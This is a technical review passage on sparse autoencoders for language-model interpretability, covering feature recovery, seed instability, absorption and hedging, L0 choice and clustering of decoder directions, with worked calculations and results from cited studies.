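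One experiment measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three active at a time. The score was the average correlation between true features and their best-matching latents. When the methods were given the true directions, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one, and optimising the code separately for each input scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the directions, sparse coding inferred the feature values over 10% better than the other methods, and its directions were about 10% closer to the true ones than the autoencoder's. A poor encoder can therefore distort the learned directions, because training fits the decoder to the encoder's codes. The gap was wider in a larger test with 1000 features in 200 dimensions.

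The evidence from a real network is mixed. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, then had GPT-4o explain 500 latents from each and use the explanations to predict when the latents fire. The median prediction score was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer, but around 0.6 for both the standard autoencoder and an iterative solver. The solver's advantage on synthetic data did not carry over to GPT-2, which O'Neill and colleagues attribute to suboptimal training. The experiments did not include TopK or JumpReLU encoders.

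### Finding the directions from activations alone

Feature directions are identifiable if the activations determine them, apart from their order, sign and scale. Low reconstruction error does not show that the directions are identifiable, because different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations.

Suppose the true feature directions in a plane are w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). Suppose also that both features are active on every input, and neither is ever more than twice as strong as the other. All activation vectors then lie in the wedge between (2, 1) and (1, 2). A dictionary with one direction along each edge of the wedge reconstructs every input exactly, with at most two non-negative latents. Its directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, although the true ones are perpendicular. The L1 penalty is also lower for this wrong dictionary, because its latent activations add up to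 about 25% less.

Inputs with only one active feature would reveal the mistake, because they lie outside the wedge. Whether the directions are identifiable therefore depends on which combinations of features occur, and cannot be determined from the reconstruction error alone.

Theoretical results for sparse autoencoders are similarly conditional. Shi and colleagues report that, in the settings Cui and colleagues (2025) analyse, even the best possible autoencoder recovers the true features only under strict sparsity conditions. Tang and colleagues (2026) study a wider family of dictionary-learning methods, including sparse autoencoders, and describe the training problem as piecewise biconvex. Within each piece, the problem is convex in the encoder when the decoder is fixed and convex in the decoder when the encoder is fixed, but not in both together. They show that different dictionaries can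 solve the problem equally well, and that the objective itself can produce dead latents and absorption (a specific latent taking over part of a general one's role). There are also positive results, such as Chen and colleagues' (2025) proof that a modified autoencoder recovers the features under an assumed model of the activations. Such a theorem applies to a real network only if the network's activations fit the model, or come close enough for the proof to still hold.

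Synthetic data allow a direct test of recovery, because the researcher knows the true directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active per input. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct L0. They counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a high cosine similarity with it, such as 0.8 or more.

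When all features were equally frequent, TopK autoencoders recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none (BatchTopK found three), although they explained about 67% of the variance of the activations. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real networks, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

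TopK found nearly all directions with an average of 20 features active, although in 100 dimensions the coherence condition guarantees recovery with at most five, even for perfectly arranged directions. The failures of the other designs are harder to interpret because the test is unusually crowded. Its k log(n/k) is about 101, roughly equal to the number of dimensions, whereas the Gemma example had about nine times as many dimensions as k log(n/k). A network with more features than its dictionary has latents would be more crowded than the Gemma example suggests, but k log(n/k) grows only logarithmically with the number of features. Still, the experiment shows that an autoencoder can explain most of the variance while finding almost none of the features.

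### Different seeds, different dictionaries

The true directions in a real network are unknown, but we can check whether repeated training runs produce the same directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights.

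They matched the latents of two dictionaries one-to-one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Between two seeds, 42% of 32,768 latents were shared in Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% of 131,000 were shared in Llama 3 8B.

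Adding seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in the others. Many of these unmatched latents had clear meanings, so the directions a single run misses include interpretable ones. Overlap between seeds fell with larger dictionaries and when more latents were active, and rose with longer training.

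Agreement also depended on the architecture, with autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty agreeing more than TopK ones. Earlier studies of smaller L1-trained dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that over 90% of latents were shared. But agreement doesn't prove that the features are correct. In the wedge example, an L1 penalty would favor the same wrong directions in every run. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test with equally frequent features, only TopK found them.

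Latents that have no match across seeds can still reflect reproducible structure. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability that a latent similar to a given one reappears in another run. Stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. Unstable latents had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but together they reflected low-dimensional subspaces that recurred across seeds.

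The explanation, which the paper tests in a synthetic model, is that some features occupy a subspace of several dimensions. An autoencoder can cover a plane with many different sets of directions, and the random seed determines which set it learns. Two runs can therefore learn the same plane but entirely different directions within it, so the subspace is better evidence about the network than the individual directions. Bhalla and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for curved features.

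### Random directions as a control

Researchers often judge a dictionary by how interpretable and useful its latents are. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good scores on such measures require learned directions at all. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three controls:

- a frozen decoder, whose directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder learns;
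- a nearly frozen decoder, whose directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values;
- a frozen encoder, whose random rows largely fix when each latent fires, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

For automated interpretability, a language model described each latent from text that activated it, and another copy used the description to predict which of 100 text passages would activate the latent. The trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the best control 0.87, where guessing would give 0.5. The other tests gave these results for BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 160:

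| Measure | Fully trained | Nearly frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Sparse probing measures how accurately a classifier can detect a concept, such as sentiment or programming language, from the few most relevant latents. Causal editing swaps latent values between two inputs, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit changes one fact, such as the country the model names, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

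The close scores weaken the case for learned directions, but less than the headline comparison suggests, because it uses the best control for each measure. The 0.69 on probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 on editing from the nearly frozen one. No single control matches the trained autoencoder throughout. Across layers, models and architectures, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

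The nearly frozen decoder can also change more than its name implies. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that value, about 30 times the typical cosine between random directions in this space. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has essentially no chance of starting within the permitted distance of a given feature, but partial alignment may be enough for good scores. Tightening the limit to 0.95, which caps the cosine with a perpendicular feature at 0.31, lowered the explained variance to 0.69 but the editing score only to 0.68, so most of the editing performance remains even with much weaker alignment.

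The fully frozen decoder is the cleaner test, and it scores 0.55 on causal editing, against 0.72 for the trained autoencoder. The true gap is probably larger, because the editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. In a run on Llama 3 8B, one frozen control explained none of the variance yet scored 0.485. Measured from that floor, the frozen decoder achieves less than a third of the trained autoencoder's improvement. The test hardly separates the methods on layer 19 of Gemma because even the trained autoencoder scored only 0.51 there, close to the floor.

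Probing is a weaker test of the directions because, in a dictionary of 73,728 latents, some will match a given concept by chance, and the classifier can choose the best one. The frozen decoder's directions were random except that they had the same overall covariance as the activations, so the angles between them contained no information about individual features. Its single-latent probing score was still within 0.03 of the trained autoencoder's. A high probing score is therefore no evidence that the angles in a dictionary reflect the network's geometry.

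## How features that occur together distort the learned directions

In the wedge example, the autoencoder learned two wrong directions because two features were always active together. Weaker forms of co-occurrence, which are common in language, also distort a dictionary. For example, every mention of Paris is a mention of a city, and a text about tax is more likely than most to mention a court. Training can lower the loss by building such regularities into the decoder directions. The form of the distortion depends on whether the dictionary has a latent for each feature and on how many latents may fire at once.

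### Absorption: a general latent that falls silent

Let p and c be perpendicular directions of length one for a general and a specific feature, such as "starts with S" and the word "short". The specific feature never occurs without the general one. If both have strength 1, the activation vector is either p or p + c whenever the general feature is present. Two dictionaries reconstruct these inputs perfectly:

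| | True pair | Absorbing pair |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | p and c | p and (p + c)/√2 |
| Code for the input p | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code for the input p + c | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Sum of activations on p + c | 2 | 1.41 |
| Cosine between the directions | 0 | 0.71 |

When the specific feature is present, the absorbing pair needs one active latent and the true pair needs two, so any sparsity term favors the absorbing pair. An ordinary encoder can produce its codes. If the general latent's encoder row is p − c, its inner product is 1 with p and 0 with p + c, so the latent switches off exactly when the specific feature appears. Its decoder direction is still p, so comparing decoder directions with the true features would not reveal that the latent misses some occurrences of the general feature.

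*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this effect and proved that the loss falls steadily along a path from the true pair to the absorbing one. On this path, the specific latent's direction is c + δp and the general latent's encoder row is p − δc, as δ goes from 0 to 1. The loss falls because the L1 penalty shrinks while reconstruction stays perfect.

They also trained an autoencoder with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features fired independently, it recovered all four. When one feature could fire only together with another, the autoencoder learned the absorbing solution for that pair and still recovered the two independent features.

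Absorption is often partial. When the strength of the general feature varied around 1, the general latent still fired on joint inputs, but only at 0.22, while the specific latent fired at 1.27. These values imply δ ≈ 0.78 and a cosine of about 0.62 between the two decoder directions. The general latent corrects for the varying strength but can only add to the reconstruction, which is presumably why the specific latent takes over less than the full amount. Absorption can also occur without a strict hierarchy. When 5% of the specific feature's appearances came without the general one, the activations implied δ ≈ 0.33 and a cosine of about 0.31.

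### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real dictionaries using a property with known labels, the first letter of a token. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the letter from the activations of Gemma 2 2B. They then compared the probes with latents from the Gemma Scope autoencoders, and no autoencoder predicted the letter as well as the probes did.

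One latent in layer 3 seems to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.81. It doesn't fire on the token "short", although the model can spell the word and the probe classifies it correctly. Instead, a latent that responds to variants of "short" fires. This second latent's decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the second latent fires about five times as strongly as the main latent does on other words, so it contributes about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent does on those words.

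An intervention supports this reading. Switching off the "short" latent hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the probe direction from the latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

For a general measure, they counted tokens on which the probe is right, all the main latents for the letter are silent, and one other latent clearly has the largest effect on the model's answer and has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe. The cosine condition is weak because roughly one random direction in nine would pass it in 2304 dimensions, so most of the evidence comes from the intervention that measures each latent's effect on the answer. The absorption rate is the number of such tokens divided by the number that the probe correctly classifies as having the letter.

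Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the general feature. It also fails beyond layer 17 of Gemma, where the model has already moved the letter information to a later token.

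### Hedging: a missing latent leaks into its neighbours

Absorption requires each feature to have its own latent. If the dictionary is too narrow and feature 2 has no latent, the latent for feature 1 can reduce the reconstruction error by including part of feature 2. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*.

A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose the latent's activation equals f₁, and the features have perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂ of length one. The best decoder direction v minimises the average squared error

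E‖f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ − f₁v‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives E[f₁(f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ − f₁v)] = 0, and therefore

v = w₁ + (E[f₁f₂] / E[f₁²]) w₂

For features that are either 0 or 1, the fraction is how often feature 2 is present when feature 1 is. If that is 30% of the time, v = w₁ + 0.3w₂, which has a cosine of 0.96 with w₁ and 0.29 with w₂. Using v instead of w₁ lowers the average squared error on inputs containing feature 1 from 0.3 to 0.21.

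A learned direction with a cosine of 0.96 with the true feature would pass any of the usual tests for a recovered feature. But its cosine of 0.29 with an unrelated direction is about 14 times the typical overlap between random directions in Gemma's 2304 dimensions.

The formula assumes that the decoder has no offset. An offset can take over the average value of feature 2, and the fraction then becomes Cov(f₁, f₂) / Var(f₁). For binary features, this is the probability of feature 2 when feature 1 is present minus its probability when feature 1 is absent. Only correlation now causes hedging, and a negative correlation produces a negative component. Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders with a single latent on two features, and their results follow this pattern:

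| Relation between the features | Chance of feature 2 with feature 1 | Chance of feature 2 without feature 1 | Predicted share of w₂ | Learned share of w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | none |
| Feature 2 requires feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | about 1/4 |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | positive if the L1 penalty is low |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | negative |

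In the independent case, the learned offset pointed along feature 2 with a length of 0.2, the feature's average value. The prediction for the hierarchical case is slightly too low because it holds the latent's activation fixed. In training, the encoder also mixes in feature 2, so the latent fires more strongly when both features are present. If the encoder and decoder adjust together, the best direction is the leading eigenvector of the activations' covariance matrix, which gives feature 2 a share of 0.25.

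When the features were positively correlated but not hierarchical, a stronger L1 penalty removed the positive component, since that component makes the latent fire on extra inputs. The stronger penalty did not help with a hierarchy or a negative correlation, where the mixed latent fires no more often than a correct one. Adding a second latent removed the hedging for both positive and negative correlation.

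### Measuring hedging without known features

The true feature directions in a real network are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues measured how an autoencoder's existing latents change when new ones are added. If an old latent contains part of a missing feature and a new latent learns that feature, the old latent's direction should lose its component along the new one. They trained an autoencoder on 250 million tokens, then trained two copies on another 250 million, one with 64 added latents and one without. To compute the hedging degree, they took the difference between each old latent's directions in the two copies, projected it onto the span of the new latents, and averaged the lengths of these projections. They then subtracted the same quantity computed for 64 random directions.

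On Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents, the hedging degree fell with width but never reached zero, and it was far higher in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer. The random baseline may be too low, because learned directions concentrate where the activations vary most, and ordinary differences between training runs probably concentrate there too. The steep fall with width is therefore better evidence of hedging than the small values that remain in wide dictionaries.

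For example, one latent added in a dictionary with 8,192 latents responded to style sheets linked from HTML pages. The old latent that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", the HTML attribute that introduces such links.

Narrowing a dictionary therefore reduces absorption but makes hedging worse, and widening it does the reverse. Both problems probably occur in practice, because even very wide dictionaries miss features and most features correlate with some others.

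### Too few or too many active latents

A dictionary can have a latent for every feature and still mix the features if too few latents are allowed to fire at once. When feature 2 is present but its latent doesn't fire, the active latents have to reconstruct it instead. In the hedging formula, f₂ then becomes the part of feature 2 that its own latent doesn't reconstruct.

*Sparse but Wrong* demonstrates this with BatchTopK autoencoders on five perpendicular features, of which two are active on average. With an L0 of 2, the autoencoder recovered all five. With an L0 of 1.8, training moved it away from the correct solution, where it had started. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, and the latents for those four all acquired a positive component of it. With negative correlations, the component was negative.

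A larger test used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, every latent was mixed. The trained dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, whereas the correct dictionary, limited to the same L0, had 4.88. The paper proves that below the true L0 the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error. Comparing reconstruction at equal sparsity, the standard way to rank autoencoder designs, would therefore rank a mixed dictionary above the correct one.

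An L0 of 18 also produced mixed directions, but many latents remained correct. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training recovered the true features, while raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents wrong.

The true L0 is unknown for language models, so *Sparse but Wrong* proposes a proxy, the average absolute cosine over all pairs of decoder directions. In the synthetic tests, this average was lowest at the true L0. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing also worked best at an L0 of roughly 200. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, including the Gemma dictionary from the earlier examples.

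An L0 of 200 is not best in every case. On the first-letter task, Gemma Scope latents scored best at an L0 of 25–50 in the earlier layers and 50–100 in the later ones. A single L0 may also be too high for some latents and too low for others, and *Sparse but Wrong* suggests this may have happened at an L0 of 750. In one Gemma layer, the proxy had a broad, shallow minimum, so the paper recommends using the proxy mainly to rule out clearly wrong L0 values.

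### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy for an L0 that is too low is to raise it, but finding a good value requires training several autoencoders at different settings. Starting with a high L0 and lowering it avoids the worst starting point but still requires a target value. JumpReLU autoencoders may need less tuning, because in the synthetic test they reached nearly the correct L0 across a wide range of penalties.

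Matryoshka training targets absorption by adding up the errors of its nested dictionaries:

L = Σ βₘ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ uses only the first m latents. In the standard version every weight βₘ is 1. An early, general latent that fell silent on "short" would raise the error of the small dictionaries, which lack the specific latent. The price is more hedging, since each early level is itself a narrow dictionary.

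Chanin and colleagues therefore tried to balance hedging against absorption. Hedging adds positive components of the specific features to a general latent's encoder row, and absorption adds negative ones, so the right weight on the inner level can make them cancel. With one general feature and three equally frequent specific ones, a weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect dictionary. When the specific features fired on 2%, 20% and 50% of the general feature's appearances, no single weight worked for all three. The best compromise left some absorption of the rarest feature and some hedging of the most frequent.

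They then trained Matryoshka autoencoders with five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, on Gemma 2 2B, using ten seeds per setting. Giving each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one kept absorption low, and it improved sparse probing and reduced feature splitting compared with both standard autoencoders and ordinary Matryoshka ones. But higher weights on the small levels did better on a test of removing a spurious concept from a classifier, and the researchers could not explain why. The balanced version also adds weights to tune and eliminates neither problem.

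### Matched directions whose latents never fire

Because of absorption, a latent can have the correct decoder direction and still fail to fire when it should. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this mismatch with true features that were known and independent. This single-author preprint from July 2026 is based mainly on toy models.

Bal trained a network like those of Elhage and colleagues to store 32 features in eight dimensions. The network represented 22 of them and dropped the other ten. He then trained TopK autoencoders with 128 latents on the network's activations and matched each feature to the latent with the largest absolute cosine similarity to it. To test each match, he presented the feature alone on 500 inputs. He calls a latent causally inert for a feature if the latent never fires on these inputs, because switching off a latent that isn't firing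 changes nothing.

In the well-trained dictionary, with four active latents, all 22 features matched a latent with an absolute cosine above 0.90. For two features, however, the matched latent never fired, even though the absolute cosine was above 0.999. In each case the network had stored two features in opposite directions, and the same latent was the best match for both. Since a latent's activation cannot be negative, it fired for only one of them.

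These two cases arise partly because the matching ignores the cosine's sign, and including the sign would exclude both. The latents were still useful for steering. Setting one of them to a negative value raised the output for the feature on which it never fired, with little effect on other features.

The degraded dictionary had 13 active latents, although fewer than two features were present on average. In the original run, 17 of the 22 best matches were inert. The abstract describes these as matches above 0.90, but the detailed results identify only one of the 17 above that threshold, at 0.92. Across three seeds, only about 11% of the features passed the threshold at this setting. In a later run with fixed numerical settings, 18 features passed and three of their latents were inert, all because of opposite pairs. On a different operating system, the counts were 19 and four. Most of the 17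 inert matches were therefore poor, and there were few inert good matches wherever Bal counted them directly.

A check on a public GPT-2 Small dictionary adds little evidence. Of 83 concepts, seven matched a latent above a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of these latents was inert.

### Whether merging is an error

All of these tests assume that separate features are the correct answer. Researchers can guarantee this in synthetic data but not in a language model. If "short" never occurs without "starts with S", the activations fit equally well with two features that never occur together, "short" and "starts with S but is not short". The absorbing dictionary is correct under that description, and it is also sparser. Chanin and colleagues think that splitting a general feature into uppercase and lowercase "L" could be useful, and suggest that absorption could help researchers recover hierarchies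 of features.

Activations alone do not identify the directions, but the way the network uses them can. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength and require an intervention for the strongest. The experiment on "short" meets that standard. The latent's effect on spelling depended on the same "starts with S" direction that a probe finds across many words, which suggests that the network uses the general property separately here. But the experiment covers only one token in one layer, and the network might not use other merged properties separately.

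Hedging is harder to defend because the mixture depends on how often features co-occur in the training text and on how many latents the researcher chose. A direction that changes when someone adds 64 latents elsewhere in the dictionary is a poor candidate for a unit of the network. Negative components are stranger still, because the negative of a feature direction need not represent anything in the network. *Sparse but Wrong* gives the example of a "French poetry" latent that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter" only because the two rarely occur together.

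If two properties almost always occur together in the same proportion, merging them into one latent barely worsens reconstruction or prediction. The merging causes harm when someone relies on the latent in the exceptional cases, for example to detect every instance of a general property or to steer one property without the other.

### How training changes the angles

Absorption can also bring specific latents closer together. If perpendicular features c₁ and c₂ both absorb the general direction p, their latents point along p + c₁ and p + c₂, which have a cosine of 0.5. Hedging has a similar but weaker effect. Two latents that each include a 0.3 share of the same missing feature have a cosine of 0.08, even if their own features are perpendicular.

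The size of this effect in real dictionaries depends on how much of each direction the shared part makes up. If two latents each had a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, as the "short" latent does, that shared component would add only about 0.014 to the cosine between them. This is less than the typical overlap between random directions, so absorbing first letters would not produce visible groups, but absorbing a general feature that makes up most of each specific latent's direction could.

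The experiments that varied L0 give the most direct evidence that the training objective produces some of the closeness. The synthetic features were perpendicular, so any overlap between their latents could come only from the autoencoder. In Gemma and Llama, the average cosine also changed with L0 while the network stayed the same. The dictionary with the smallest cosines is not necessarily the most faithful, because features that occur together might have similar directions in the network itself. Choosing L0 by the lowest average cosine could hide that similarity.

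## How clustering is measured and what has been found

Researchers first noticed that related latents have similar decoder directions, and later measured how strong the tendency is. The early evidence was maps and lists of neighbours that readers had to judge by eye. Later studies compare the angles between latents' decoder directions with how often the latents fire together, and some recent ones examine how latents affect the model's output.

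### Neighbourhoods on early maps

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on a one-layer language model. As the dictionary grew, a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data in letters and digits, was replaced by three and then by many more. Of the three, one fires mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and one on strings that encode ordinary text. To see whether related latents lie close together, the researchers plotted all the decoder directions in two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours near it. The plot had tight groups for base64, Arabic script and many other contexts.

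*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) uses cosine similarity to explore the much larger dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet. The latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco, are near the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are farther away, and those for tourist destinations such as the Isle of Skye are farther still. The neighbourhood of an immunology latent has distinct groups for weakened immunity, particular diseases and laboratory techniques. Latents for legal and social immunity are well apart from these groups. The latents around one for inner conflict do not form clean groups. A region about balancing tradeoffs borders one about opposing principles, and a region about emotional struggle is some distance from both.

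A flat map cannot accurately show the distances between latent directions. Two unit vectors with cosine c are √(2 − 2c) apart, so unrelated directions are all about 1.41 apart, and a cosine of 0.5 only shortens the distance to 1. Thousands of directions can be almost equally far from one another in thousands of dimensions, but at most three points can be in a plane. UMAP must therefore draw some unrelated latents closer together than others, so the size of an island on the map and the width of the gap beside it are weak evidence about the dictionary.

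Lists of neighbours avoid this distortion when the cosines are computed in the full space, as in Templeton and colleagues' work. They still need a baseline, because every latent has a nearest neighbour. Among 16,384 random directions in the 2304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, a direction's nearest neighbour typically has a cosine of about 0.08 with it. Also, a reader who knows that two latents are neighbours can usually think of some link between them.

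### Two kinds of affinity

An affinity is a number for each pair of latents that is larger the closer they are. The decoder cosine, vᵢ·vⱼ, is a geometric affinity. Co-activation gives a statistical affinity, calculated only from counts of how often each latent fires with and without the other.

Suppose a researcher cuts a text collection into 1,000 blocks. Latent i fires in 100 of them, latent j in 50, and both in 40:

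| | j fires | j silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| i fires | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| i silent | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Write n₁₁ for the 40 blocks with both, n₁₀ for the 60 with only i, n₀₁ for the 10 with only j, and n₀₀ for the 890 with neither. The phi coefficient is

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √((n₁₁ + n₁₀)(n₀₁ + n₀₀)(n₁₁ + n₀₁)(n₁₀ + n₀₀))

which here is (40 × 890 − 60 × 10) / √(100 × 900 × 50 × 950), or about 0.54. It equals the ordinary correlation between two variables that are 1 when a latent fires and 0 when it doesn't. Jaccard similarity divides the blocks with both latents by the blocks with at least one:

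J = n₁₁ / (n₁₁ + n₁₀ + n₀₁) = 40/110 ≈ 0.36

If the two latents fired independently at the same rates, we would expect them to share only five blocks. The table compares the example with that case for all five affinities that Li and colleagues tried in *The Geometry of Concepts*:

| Affinity | Definition | Example | Independent latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi coefficient | as above | 0.54 | 0 |
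| Jaccard similarity | as above | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Dice coefficient | 2n₁₁ / (2n₁₁ + n₁₀ + n₀₁) | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Overlap coefficient | n₁₁ / (blocks with the rarer latent) | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Simple matching | (n₁₁ + n₀₀) / (all blocks) | 0.93 | 0.86 |

Simple matching is nearly useless for rare latents, because it counts the many blocks where neither fires as agreement. Jaccard similarity is inflated for latents that fire often. Two independent latents that each fire in 900 of the 1,000 blocks fire together in about 810, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.82. Phi is zero for independent latents, whether they fire rarely or often.

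Phi favors pairs that fire at similar frequencies, which is a drawback when one latent is general and the other specific. If j fired only in blocks where i fires, all 50 of its blocks would be shared, but phi would reach only 0.69 because i fires twice as often. The overlap coefficient would be 1, as it is for any nested pair.

The length of the block also affects what co-occurrence counts measure. Counts over single tokens measure which latents combine in one activation vector, while counts over long blocks measure shared topics. For example, latents for "northern" and "southern" will rarely fire on the same token, but both may fire in the same weather report. Absorption widens this difference, because a general latent can fail to fire on exactly the tokens where a specific one fires and still fire elsewhere in the same text.

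### From affinities to groups

Spectral clustering turns a table of affinities into groups:

1. Put the affinities in a matrix A, and rescale it so that latents with many strong connections don't dominate.
2. Find the k eigenvectors of the rescaled matrix with the largest eigenvalues, where k is the number of groups the researcher wants.
3. Give each latent k coordinates, namely its entries in those eigenvectors.
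4. Group the latents by these coordinates with an ordinary method such as k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres.

In an example with four latents, the affinity is 1 between latents 1 and 2 and between latents 3 and 4, and 0.1 for every other pair. The leading eigenvector is (1, 1, 1, 1), which does not separate the latents. The next is (1, 1, −1, −1), and its signs split them into the expected pairs. The method returns k groups for any table of affinities, even one with no groups in it.

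To compare two groupings of the same latents, researchers use mutual information, which measures how much one label reduces uncertainty about the other. Two random groupings share a little by accident, so the adjusted version subtracts the amount expected by chance:

AMI = (MI − expected MI) / (average entropy of the two groupings − expected MI)

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) averages 0 for unrelated groupings and equals 1 for identical ones. Groupings that mostly agree can still have a low AMI. If two methods each divide thousands of latents into equal halves and agree on 80% of them, the AMI is only about 0.28.

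### The code and mathematics group

Li and colleagues applied these tools to the layer-12 dictionary of Gemma 2 2B, using co-occurrence counts over 256-token blocks from 50,000 documents. They counted a latent as firing when its activation exceeded 1. They call the resulting groups lobes.

With two lobes, one contained latents that fire on code and mathematics, and the other contained latents that fire on English prose. With three, the code and mathematics lobe stayed largely the same, and the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. To label the lobes, the researchers ran another 10,000 documents through the model and recorded, for each block, which lobe had the largest share of its latents firing. The documents came from the Pile, a text collection that records each document's source, so the researchers could see which lobe was most active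 on each kind of document. The code and mathematics lobe appeared with all five affinities, but phi gave the best match with the decoder directions, possibly because it corrects for frequency.

They measured the match in two ways. One was the AMI between the lobes and a separate spectral clustering based on decoder cosines. The other was the accuracy of a logistic regression that predicts a latent's lobe from its decoder direction, trained on 80% of the latents and tested on the rest. Each had its own null model:

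- For the AMI, they randomly reassigned the labels of the cosine-based clusters. The observed value was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled ones.
- For the classifier, they replaced the decoder directions with random unit vectors. The observed accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the result for random vectors.

Li and colleagues also found the link without grouping the latents. They paired each latent with its nearest neighbours by decoder cosine, and these pairs had higher phi coefficients than random pairs. The difference was smaller in layer 0 than in layer 12.

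These results leave no reasonable doubt that co-activation and direction depend on each other in this dictionary. But the figure of 954 standard deviations does not measure the strength of that link, because with 16,384 latents even a weak link can be many standard deviations above chance. If both methods split the dictionary into equal halves, for example, shuffled labels would give AMI values with a standard deviation of about 0.00006. An AMI of 0.06 would then be more than 950 standard deviations above chance, although the methods would agree on only 64% of the latents, compared with 50% by guessing. In a dictionary ten times as large, the same agreement would be about ten times as many standard deviations above chance. The 64% only illustrates the point and does not estimate the real agreement, since the lobes in the experiment need not be equal halves.

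The tests also do not show that the lobes are separate. If decoder directions formed a continuous band from pure prose to pure code, with co-activation changing gradually along it, spectral clustering would still cut the band somewhere in both tables of affinities, and the two cuts would agree far more often than chance. A classifier could also predict from a feature's direction which side of the cut it was on. The tests would reject both null models by a wide margin, even though the band has no gap.

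### The shape of the whole cloud

A long band in the decoder directions would show up in the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, which measure how widely the directions spread along each main axis. For 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, random matrix theory predicts that nearly all eigenvalues would lie between 0.39 and 1.89 times their average, so no axis would be much wider than the others.

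Li and colleagues found instead that the 100 largest eigenvalues roughly follow a power law, with the i-th proportional to i raised to a fixed negative power. In layer 12, in the middle of the model, the exponent was −0.47, so the largest eigenvalue was about nine times the hundredth. In layers 0 and 24, at either end, the exponents were −0.24 and −0.25, and the largest was about three times the hundredth. The eigenvalues of the activation vectors fell more slowly and fitted a power law less well. The researchers suggest that middle layers may compress information into fewer axes, but they do not settle where the power law comes from.

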